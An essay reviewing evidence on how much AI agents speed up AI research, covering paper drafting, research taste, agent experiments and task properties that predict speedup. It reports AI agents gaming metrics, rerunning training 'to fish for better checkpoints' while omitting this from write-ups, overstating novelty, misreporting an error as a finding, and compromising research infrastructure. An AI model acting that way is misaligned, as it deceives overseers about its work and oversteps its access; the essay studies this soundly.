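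Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, thinks some of the growth is real. She believes that AI lets people get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that arXiv has tied the amount of published science to the time its volunteers can spare. Submission totals can't settle the disagreement, because they count a thin paper the same as a major result.

### Systems that draft whole papers

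Some tools draft an entire paper but leave the author in charge. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes one that works section by section, sorts the paper's claims and looks for gaps. The researchers used it to help write their own paper, and a person reviewed, revised and approved everything it produced.

Kong and colleagues describe three other systems that also do the research. The AI Scientist produced papers for about $15 each. FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. ARIS ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed claims that its results did not support, and revised its draft until its review score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. The reviews were part of the same overnight process, so the higher score is weak evidence of what an expert would think.

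Expert reviewers have so far given such papers mixed reviews. Hazra and colleagues note that some have been accepted at conference workshops, which usually have lower standards than the main conference. Kong and colleagues conclude that fully automated systems do not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences. Even a good review may be weak evidence that the work is sound, since a fluent paper can overstate its results. In the audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, an AI judge that saw only the finished papers was barely better than chance at spotting flawed research.

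Checking such papers can take longer than producing them. If an expert needs four hours to check each of FARS's 100 papers, she will spend 400 hours checking what the system produced in 228. Under arXiv's limit, one person would need more than four years to submit them all.

### Is drafting part of thinking?

A common objection to AI drafts is that authors work out what they think by writing. Suppose a researcher writes that ordering examples from easy to hard helps because the model learns to carry digits before it sees long numbers. To justify "because", she looks at her data again and notices that the easy problems are also shorter. Her experiment can't show whether difficulty or length mattered, so she needs another run. If AI had written the sentence, she might have accepted it without checking the data.

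Some evidence fits this worry. Noy and Zhang's participants mostly accepted what ChatGPT gave them, and programmers in the study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues understood their own code less well when AI had helped write it. The old link between complex prose and publication fits too, but it could exist only because careful researchers also tend to write well. None of these studies tested the worry directly. A direct test would give researchers an experiment with a hidden flaw, have half draft the discussion section themselves and half use AI, and count how many in each group notice the flaw.

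One reply is that authors can work out the argument themselves and have AI write the prose. Avasthi wrote her criticism of arXiv roughly this way. She gave Claude her complaints and ideas, had it organize them into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft wherever she disagreed.

But organizing ideas is arguably part of the argument, and the abstract trial suggests that it is a poor part to delegate to AI. The AI abstracts were weakest in how their sentences connected, and editing did not fix this. The researcher can reduce the problem by settling the structure before she asks AI for prose. For each claim, she could write one line naming the result behind it and another listing what else could explain that result. AI can also help her think, as it did for the theory authors who found gaps in their papers after getting its feedback.

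Researchers who still work out the argument themselves give up much of the time AI could save. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours writing a paper, with 12 hours on working out the argument, 20 on drafting and polishing, and 8 on checking. AI cuts the drafting and polishing to 4 hours, but checking rises to 12 because she did not write the sentences. If she still works out the argument herself, the paper takes 28 hours, a speedup of 1.4. If she skips that step, it takes 16 hours, a speedup of 2.5, but she may never notice a flaw such as her easy problems also being her short ones.

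## How much does AI help decide what to research and how?

Before the researcher with the arithmetic experiment can work out an argument, she has to make at least six other kinds of decision.

| Decision | In the arithmetic project | When a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Whether the order of training examples deserves two weeks | Perhaps years later, if nobody uses the result |
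| Propose a method | A rule for ranking problems by difficulty | When the score doesn't rise |
| Design a fair experiment | What to hold constant and which problems to test on | Often never, because the code still produces a number |
| Pick the next step | Whether to repeat the runs or try longer numbers | Within hours or days |
| Interpret the results | Whether difficulty or length explains the gain | When someone else can't reproduce it |
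| Stop | Whether to drop the idea | Never, if she drops a good one |

Studies of AI's research judgement have measured how good its choices are. None timed researchers making these decisions with and without AI, so none measured how much AI speeds them up.

### Choosing a problem

People chose the problem in almost every test of AI research, so there is little evidence on how well AI would choose one. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models can generate promising research directions.

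More suggestions can make choosing harder, though. Anthropic describes a surge in ideas, tools and initiatives among its staff, far more than the company can pursue. If a model gives a researcher 30 ideas in a minute and she needs half an hour to assess each one, assessing them all will take her 15 hours. This may be one reason OpenAI's researchers use agents so little for planning.

### Proposing a method

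AI's best result comes from Anthropic's April 2026 project on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. AI agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, sending predictions to a server that returned a score. One of the agents' methods, which closed 68% of the gap, resembled the arithmetic researcher's idea. It trained the strong model first on the half of the examples whose labels the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them.

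The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents started with those methods and could also invent new ones. The 23% therefore shows how well the four methods worked after a week of tuning, not what the researchers could have achieved by inventing their own.

The problem also suited agents unusually well. It had a single score, each training run took less than two hours, and the agents could submit any number of answers. Some agents got around the task, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. For example, one agent found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model.

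The methods transferred unevenly to new kinds of data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method closed 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best closed 75% on math but made performance on coding worse. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, where it raised the score by half a point, a difference that chance could explain. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had closed 78% of the original gap. Anthropic may therefore never have tested the 97% method on its production systems.

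Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared agents with a stronger human result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. The human result was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a human-written paper that neither agent had seen, and neither had internet access.

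Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it also slowed training considerably. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after comparing scores at similar training times and excluding gains from outside the task's scope, and even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement.

The difference probably has more to do with the human baseline than with the models. The Opus 4.6 agents that did so well in April were compared with a week of human tuning, whereas Fable 5 was compared with a published invention. Weaker models can't explain the difference, because Fable 5 is newer than Opus 4.6.

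Knowing about SDPO was not enough to match it either. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Someone who knows a good idea still has to judge whether a poor early result is due to a flaw in the idea or a mistake in the code.

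AI research ideas can also turn out worse than they first seem. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea, written either by an expert or by a language model. Reviewers at first preferred the AI ideas, but after they saw the results, their scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which erased the AI's lead. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so scores may fall less for ideas from current models.

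AI may be better at comparing ideas than at inventing them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. The AI systems were sometimes more accurate than human experts.

Such predictions may save only a modest amount of testing time. Suppose a researcher has two ideas, only one of which works, and each takes ten working days to test. If she tests them in random order and stops when one works, she needs 1.5 tests on average. If a model picks the right one first 65% of the time, she needs 1.35 tests on average, which saves a day and a half. A perfect predictor would save five days. The benefit is larger if she has more ideas than she can test.

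Newer models may also propose better methods. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes, and every run of both models cut training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable introduced new ideas, but according to the title, it also leads in specification gaming, another name for metric gaming.

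### Designing a fair experiment

The models that gave Epoch AI promising research directions struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, according to Hong and colleagues.

A mistake like this can change a conclusion. If a model is right in 80% of the runs it finishes, but 22% of all runs are cut off and counted as wrong, its score drops to 62%. In the arithmetic experiment, hard problems probably need longer answers, so a low limit would cut those off most often. The researcher might conclude that her model can't do hard arithmetic when it only ran out of space.

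Poor experiments also hurt the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where the researchers behind two unpublished projects rejected the agents' papers. One project was to find out whether changing a language model's parameters can separate and control its personality traits. The other was to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, or a similar model for data in tables, becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs for experiments.

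The agents' first ideas resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped any that failed.

A small test can easily reject a good idea. Suppose ordering really does raise accuracy from 66% to 68%, and the researcher tests each model on its own random sample of 100 problems. The standard error of the measured difference is

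√(0.66 × 0.34/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) = 0.066

or 6.6 points, more than three times the real gain. The better model would fail to come out ahead about 40% of the time. With 10,000 problems per model, this would happen about once in 700 tries, ignoring other sources of variation. Since the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, each hasty rejection left them with weaker ones.

### Picking the next step

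Much of a research project consists of smaller decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions, using records of Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In each of 129 sessions, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took the work off course. Models proposed a next step based only on what had happened before that moment. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

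Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points because the sample has 129 moments.

The models have an advantage in this test because it uses moments when the researcher went wrong, and many sensible alternatives will beat a move already known to be a mistake. Anthropic chose these moments to compare models over time on hard decisions, and says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison with human judgement. When it ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

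These two results give a rough idea of how a model would do on a typical decision. If *s* is the share of decisions on which the researcher's move is strong, then

model's win rate = 0.64 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s

The model wins less than half the time if researchers choose well in more than 32% of cases, and about 29% of the time if they choose well in 80%. These estimates assume that every decision resembles one of the two sets and that the 20% win rate applies to Mythos Preview.

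A model that usually loses could still help a researcher who can recognize its better suggestions, but Anthropic didn't test this. The judge could also see what the researcher's choice led to, but had to predict what the model's would have led to.

### Interpreting results and deciding when to stop

The agents with six-day projects drew broad conclusions from small experiments. The one working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the human project, called the step from a few failures to that general claim "a huge leap". The agent had 110 hours left before its original deadline but never resumed looking for a method that worked.

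The agent studying personality traits also stopped exploring too soon. It had planned 42 hours of open-ended work but settled on a method after five.

Both agents could ask an AI reviewer for criticism. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review tools. Deciding which flaws required a new experiment was a bigger problem than finding them. It is unclear how good the reviewer was, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

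GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, made a different mistake on the alarm question. It spent most of its $3,000 trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate on a larger scale, and the money ran out in just over two days. It did find a dataset with real changes over time, whereas the Opus agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

These results come from only two research questions, and the strongest current models may do better. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, as they disclose. But the reviewers' scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 are so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the outcome. The agents' engineering was better than expected. Before the experiments, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted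 that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

Agents trying to raise a score may interpret their results less honestly. Owen and Bye found that both models in the SDPO test had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups also made copied or useless methods sound new. In the six-day projects, by contrast, the agents gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them.

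Epoch AI tested models on its own work again in November 2026 and found related weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Across all tasks, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to judge when more work was needed.

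Deciding whether to stop is easier in some tests than in real research. In a speedrun test by Prime Intellect, for example, agents know from the start that a better method exists, which the arithmetic researcher can't be sure of.

### Is research taste the limit?

These results fit two views of what AI can do for research. One is that research taste will still limit research progress, however many experiments agents can run. Anthropic considers it possible that more computing power and data can't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

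Others think most progress doesn't need much research taste. Anthropic points out that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at that. Wen and colleagues add that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether agents need it or just a wide variety of ideas.

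Testing more ideas can make up for choosing worse ones when each test is cheap. Suppose 10% of an experienced researcher's ideas work and 1% of an agent's do. If the researcher tests ten ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Agents need to test about 105 ideas for the same chance, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵ is also 65%. At $50 per test, that costs $5,250 instead of $500, which few labs would mind, but at $100,000 per test it costs $10.5 million instead of $1 million.

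Testing more ideas also produces more false successes. If 5% of useless ideas look good by chance, the agents' 105 ideas will yield about one real success and five false ones. The researcher's ten ideas will yield one real success and, on average, half a false one. Someone has to work out which of the agents' six apparent successes to trust, and that again takes taste. Anthropic similarly expects the main difficulty in safety research to shift from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

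The calculation assumes that every attempt is a separate idea, but agents tend to converge on similar ideas. In the April project, people gave each agent a different starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon converged and closed less than 70% of the gap instead of 97%.

Wen and colleagues measured this loss of variety with entropy, which is higher when agents spread their work evenly over more types of method:

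entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each *p* is the share of agents using one type. If nine agents all use different types, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If six use one type and three use another, it is 0.9. Vague directions from people kept the variety high. Detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse, partly because many of them clustered around the same few methods, and a fixed workflow also hurt. A small amount of human direction therefore made a large difference, though it took little more than a hint for each agent.

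*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that volume helps up to a point. Within ten rounds, a search that tested models' ideas and built on the best ones found a training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one, and cut the time to pretrain a small model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the models tended to run out of better ideas early. Training a model to propose ideas that score well raised the average score but not the best score, because the model converged on simple ideas. This is a serious weakness because research can gain more from one excellent idea than from many decent ones.

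| Question | If taste is the lasting limit | If most progress is incremental | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do more attempts bring? | Gains that soon level off | Steady improvement | Large early gains, then few better ideas |
| Do agents' discoveries work elsewhere? | Often not, because agents exploit the test they have | Yes, once agents test on more data and models | One April method worked on math and coding; another did little in production |
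| Will better models handle open questions? | Much more slowly than tasks with a score | Yes, after a delay, as happened with coding | Next-step choices improved, but experts rejected both six-day papers |
| Who will advance fastest? | Groups with the best researchers | Groups with the most computing power | No direct test |

Agents could make researchers much more productive even if their research taste doesn't improve. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, and suggests that people could spend most of their time on it and leave the rest to Claude. If direction is 5% of the work, each person could direct up to 20 times as much research. But agents have also made poor choices about how to design experiments, how to interpret results and when to stop. If people keep those tasks too, and their share of the work rises to 30%, the maximum falls to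 about 3.3 times.

For now, the view that taste is the limit fits open questions better, while the incremental view fits problems with a reliable score and experiments that take few resources. The evidence that taste will remain the limit is much weaker. Models got better at choosing the next step within five months, and OpenAI's researchers credit Codex with helping to find key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

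A more direct test would give agents the same open question with budgets of $3,000, $30,000 and $300,000, and have experts grade the best paper from each without knowing its budget. If the papers kept improving as the budget grew, trying more things would be helping, but it would not have made up for poor judgement if the $300,000 paper still drew a sweeping conclusion from a few small experiments.

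## What properties of a task predict a large speedup?

Agents do well on research problems with a reliable score and experiments that take little time or compute. If other properties also predict speedup, a researcher could use them to estimate how much an agent will help before she delegates a task. Eight properties are plausible predictors, and each affects a term in the formula for expected human time, such as the agent's chance of success or the time a person spends checking its work. Most of the evidence is about whether agents succeed, because few studies have timed people.

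### Length in human hours

On a long task, an agent has more chances to make a mistake that it doesn't notice or can't repair. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured the effect of length on 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each AI agent about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to its results:

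p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A larger *β* means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. Task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models.

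Agents reached 80% success only on tasks one-sixth to one-quarter as long as *h*. The formula therefore implies that doubling a task's length cut the odds of success by 42–50%, close to the halving in OpenAI's March data.

A task's length predicts the speedup less well than it predicts success, because AI succeeds less often on long tasks but saves more time when it does. With OpenAI's October success rates and 30 minutes to brief the AI and check its work, the speedup is about 1.4 times for both a three-hour task and a six-hour task.

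Published time horizons are also imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 if the human completion times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other. An agent with a published horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon of about 4 hours or 23 hours.

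### Cheap automatic checking

If a program can check the result, the agent can correct its own work and the researcher has less to do. The second benefit can matter more than the success rate. Suppose again that a task takes three hours by hand, briefing takes 10 minutes and the agent succeeds 79% of the time:

| Checking time | Expected human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 + 10 + 0.21 × 180 = 57.8 minutes | 3.1 |
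| 90 minutes | 10 + 90 + 0.21 × 180 = 137.8 minutes | 1.3 |

An agent that succeeds only 35% of the time would also give a speedup of 1.3 if its work took 10 minutes to check.

AI companies can also train models more easily on tasks that a program can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. Models may therefore do well on checkable tasks partly because they were trained on them. If companies learn to train models with AI judges instead, this advantage could shrink.

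### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

An automatic check can also miss much of what people want. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed 15 of its code changes by hand, none was ready to merge.

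Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR's reviewers estimated that these four needed an average of 26 minutes of further human work, compared with an average of 42 minutes for all 15.

If briefing and review took another 20 minutes, a maintainer would spend 62 minutes per task instead of 78, a speedup of about 1.3. So an agent that never succeeds unaided can still save a little time. The repair times are rough guesses, though, and the maintainers didn't make them. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and formatting, which matter less for a script a researcher will use for a week.

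METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March 2026. Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026) reports that the review covered 296 AI-generated changes, and that many of those that passed the tests failed the maintainers' standards. Some broke unrelated code, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, so these results don't show the best they could do.

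### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since added tasks that programs can't easily grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

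Models have still made visible progress on such tasks. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no evaluation was useful, unless being useful is a stricter standard than meeting the bar. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

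The evaluation task doesn't isolate the effect of checking. To design a useful evaluation for METR, a model also has to know what METR already has and what it needs, and much of that may not be written down.

### Fast feedback

Unlike a check at the end, feedback during the work lets an agent test changes as it goes, and faster feedback lets it test more of them. In ten hours, an agent can try up to 600 changes if each test takes one minute, but only five on one machine if each change needs a two-hour training run.

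Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed attempts and concluded that agents struggled where they had no clear feedback or had to go looking for information. Agents have become better at using the feedback they get. GPT-4 had repeated actions that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. (The two sets of failures are not equally hard, since o1 failed on more difficult tasks.)

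### Messiness

Real tasks often have several properties that make them harder for models. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

AI agents, however, improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This suggests that messiness delays success without preventing it. Company data are less encouraging. Naam finds that the horizon in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This may be because even METR's messier tasks are tidy compared with daily research, or because OpenAI's researchers gave their agents harder work as the agents improved.

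### Clear specification

When a request is vague, an agent has to guess. Suppose the researcher asks an agent to remove duplicates from her arithmetic problems without saying whether 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are the same problem. If her project is about how models learn addition, the agent's choice could change her results. She can specify this in the briefing in a minute, but she might need an hour to notice the wrong choice later.

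There is little direct evidence on how much a clear specification helps by itself. Agents do better on MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, than on METR's older task suite. METR has suggested this is because MirrorCode's specifications are precise and checkable, or because AI companies already train models on similar tasks. The scores can't separate these explanations.

Besides describing the main function clearly, a specification has to cover everything else that would make the researcher reject the work, including requirements that seem too obvious to mention. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent left out tests and documentation even though METR had read all 18 task descriptions and found them clear, and the projects had documented their conventions.

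### Unwritten local knowledge

Experts are fast partly because they know where things are and why somebody built them that way, which an agent doesn't know at the start. In an experiment on METR's code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

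A job that takes a maintainer 20 minutes may therefore be as hard for an agent as one that takes a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours. A researcher who judges difficulty by her own speed will expect too much of the agent. She also has less to gain than a contractor, because the agent would save her only 20 minutes.

The same effect applies to published time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times are probably longer than professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs, because the people METR timed had much less context.

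A researcher can give the AI some of the knowledge it lacks by writing it down. If she spends 15 minutes writing notes on her group's cluster and they help with 30 later tasks, that is half a minute per task. Writing down knowledge that she needs only once may take longer than applying it herself.

### Similarity to public examples

A model trained on many similar programs may have already learned the method and which mistakes are common. It may also find an existing solution. In several of METR's 2025 attempts, the agent found the maintainers' solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts.

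The best reported scores were 37% on code for new methods and more than 76% on bug fixes in established projects. The gap supports the idea that this property matters, but the two kinds of task differ in other ways, such as how well the surrounding code is documented.

A possible counterexample comes from WeirdML, a benchmark of deliberately unusual machine learning tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon on these tasks rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. However, the human times were estimated rather than measured, for a median AI researcher working without AI, so 38 hours could be far off. An unusual task may also be solvable with ordinary methods, in which case a model only needs to recognize which method applies.

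### Cost of a mistake

Rare mistakes can cancel most of the time AI saves if each one wastes many hours. In an earlier example, hidden errors that wasted 20 hours each cut the speedup from 2.7 to 1.4. If each had wasted only 10 minutes, the speedup would hardly have changed.

When the stakes are high, people also check more carefully and give agents fewer permissions, so briefing and checking take more human time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents compromised research infrastructure, which is an extreme example of the delay a mistake can cause. But no study has given agents the same task at different stakes and measured the difference in human time, so the evidence for this property is mostly arithmetic.

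### Many attempts in parallel

An agent that usually fails can still be useful if it can try many times and somebody can recognize the best attempt. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave people and agents the same seven machine learning engineering problems. Each problem came with a starting program, one to six H100 GPUs and a way to measure progress. The 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

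| Total time per problem | Who did better |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents, with four times the human score |
| 8 hours | People, narrowly |
| 32 hours | People, with twice the best agent's score |

These times are totals over separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. People could spend 32 hours on four eight-hour attempts, while agents could split the same time into many short ones. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the program they started with, but agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people and occasionally found a very good one. Both models wrote a kernel that beat those of all nine experts who tried that problem.

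People gained more from extra time than agents did, perhaps because they learned more about the problem as they worked. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that people could also use AI models for help, so the agents weren't compared with unaided people. The agents used models from 2024. Today people would probably take much longer to overtake them, since Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving one kernel after six hours.

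Wijk and colleagues note that their test problems had clearer goals and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering. This matters when an AI makes several attempts in parallel, because the value of those attempts depends on how quickly the researcher can choose among them. Suppose each attempt at a three-hour task has an independent 25% chance of success, briefing the AI takes 10 minutes, and the researcher does the task by hand if every attempt fails. Four attempts would include at least one success 68% of the time. If a program identifies a successful attempt and the researcher spends 20 minutes confirming it, her expected time is 81 minutes, a speedup of 2.2. If she has to check the attempts herself, at 20 minutes each, until she finds one that works, her expected time is 122 minutes, a speedup of 1.5. At 90 minutes per check, she would on average spend longer checking than doing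 the task by hand.

### Testing the properties against each other

There is a plausible reason for each property to matter, but that doesn't show which ones do once task length is taken into account. A LessWrong post, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, examined this by having GPT-5.4 rate METR's tasks on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could easily check its score and whether the task resembled the agent's training data. The post then compared how well four models did on each task with what the task's length predicted.

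Only one property, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a significant effect in the expected direction. The effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures.

All the tasks came from a suite that programs can grade, so they may not differ enough in the properties that matter most. The ratings were also crude, since most allowed only yes or no. The author still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task, and suspects that familiarity and the chance to improve a score in small steps explain much of the difference. Kwa and colleagues did find that messiness had an effect in a similar set of tasks, perhaps because a total of 16 factors is less noisy than a single rating. For now, a researcher has better reason to use the properties together than to rely on any one of them.

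### Serving code and debugging

Two results from OpenAI seem at first not to fit these properties. Agents complete only 25% of serving-code tasks unaided, although engineers can test that code. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of the real research bugs in OpenAI's test, even though debugging is open-ended.

Debugging usually has a clear goal, even though the search for the cause is open-ended. When Claude traced the crash in Anthropic's training jobs, success meant that the jobs stopped failing. Claude could also get the information it needed from the running jobs, without asking anyone.

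Serving code may be less testable than it seems, because the available tests cover only part of what the code has to do. A change can pass them and still fail under heavy traffic. The work may also depend on knowledge of a company's own systems.

These explanations are plausible, but they were made after the results were known, and eight properties are enough to explain almost any result. A better test would have people rate tasks on these properties first and compare the ratings with outcomes later. Nobody has published such a test on ordinary research work.

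### Researchers choose what to delegate

Serving code may also look harder for agents than it is because engineers keep the easy tasks. Suppose OpenAI's engineers face 100 serving tasks, do the 60 easiest and delegate the other 40. Agents complete 25% of those, or 10 tasks. If agents would also have completed 80% of the 60 easy tasks, their success rate on all 100 would have been 58%.

Selective delegation can also make a kind of task look easier for AI than it is. If researchers ask for help with planning only when the options are clear and the costs are already written down, a high success rate would be weak evidence of how well AI handles ordinary planning.

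Short tasks are often also familiar, clearly specified and quick to check, so an apparent effect of length may partly come from those other properties. Researchers could address this by listing tasks in advance and randomly choosing which to delegate to AI, including some they would normally do themselves. Comparing tasks of similar length would then show more clearly whether familiarity or ease of checking affects the speedup.

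### Rating a new task

A researcher can still use the properties to make a rough estimate before she delegates a task:

1. Estimate how long the task would take you, and how long it would take a capable newcomer. Your own time is *H*. The newcomer's time is a better guide to how hard the agent will find it.
2. Choose the check before you write the briefing, and estimate how long it will take.
3. List what a newcomer would have to ask you. Add the time needed to write down the answers to the briefing.
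4. Guess the chance of success from your last few similar tasks. Lower it if feedback is slow or the method is new.
5. Estimate how often the check would miss an error, and how much time that error would waste.
6. Delegate if pH is larger than b + c + md, assuming that a failed attempt leaves nothing usable.

Suppose the researcher with the arithmetic experiment wants her program to resume from the right batch after a crash. Her answers might look like this:

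| Property | Her answer | Terms it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three hours for her, five for a newcomer | H, p |
| Automatic check | Compare a run that restarts with one that doesn't | c, m |
| Feedback | Each test run takes a few minutes | p |
| Specification | Batch 12,001 must follow batch 12,000 | b, p |
| Local knowledge | One undocumented setting in her data loader | b, p |
| Public examples | Many, for standard data loaders | p |
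| Cost of a mistake | 20 hours of misleading experiments | d |
| Parallel attempts | Easy, since a program can compare the runs | p |

She allows 15 minutes for the briefing and 10 for the check, and guesses that the agent will succeed 70% of the time. She also assumes that 2% of outputs contain an error the check misses, which adds an average of 24 minutes. Her expected time is 15 + 10 + 54 + 24 = 103 minutes, a speedup of about 1.7. Delegating would save time at any success rate above 27%.

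If she only read the code, she might spend 40 minutes and miss an error in 10% of outputs. Her expected time would then be 15 + 40 + 54 + 120 = 229 minutes, longer than doing the job herself. The agent is equally good in both cases, so whether she should delegate depends on how she checks its work.

Her guesses will be poor at first. If she records each guess and its outcome, after 20 similar tasks she can estimate the success rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to decide this case, because she expects a 70% success rate and needs only 27%.
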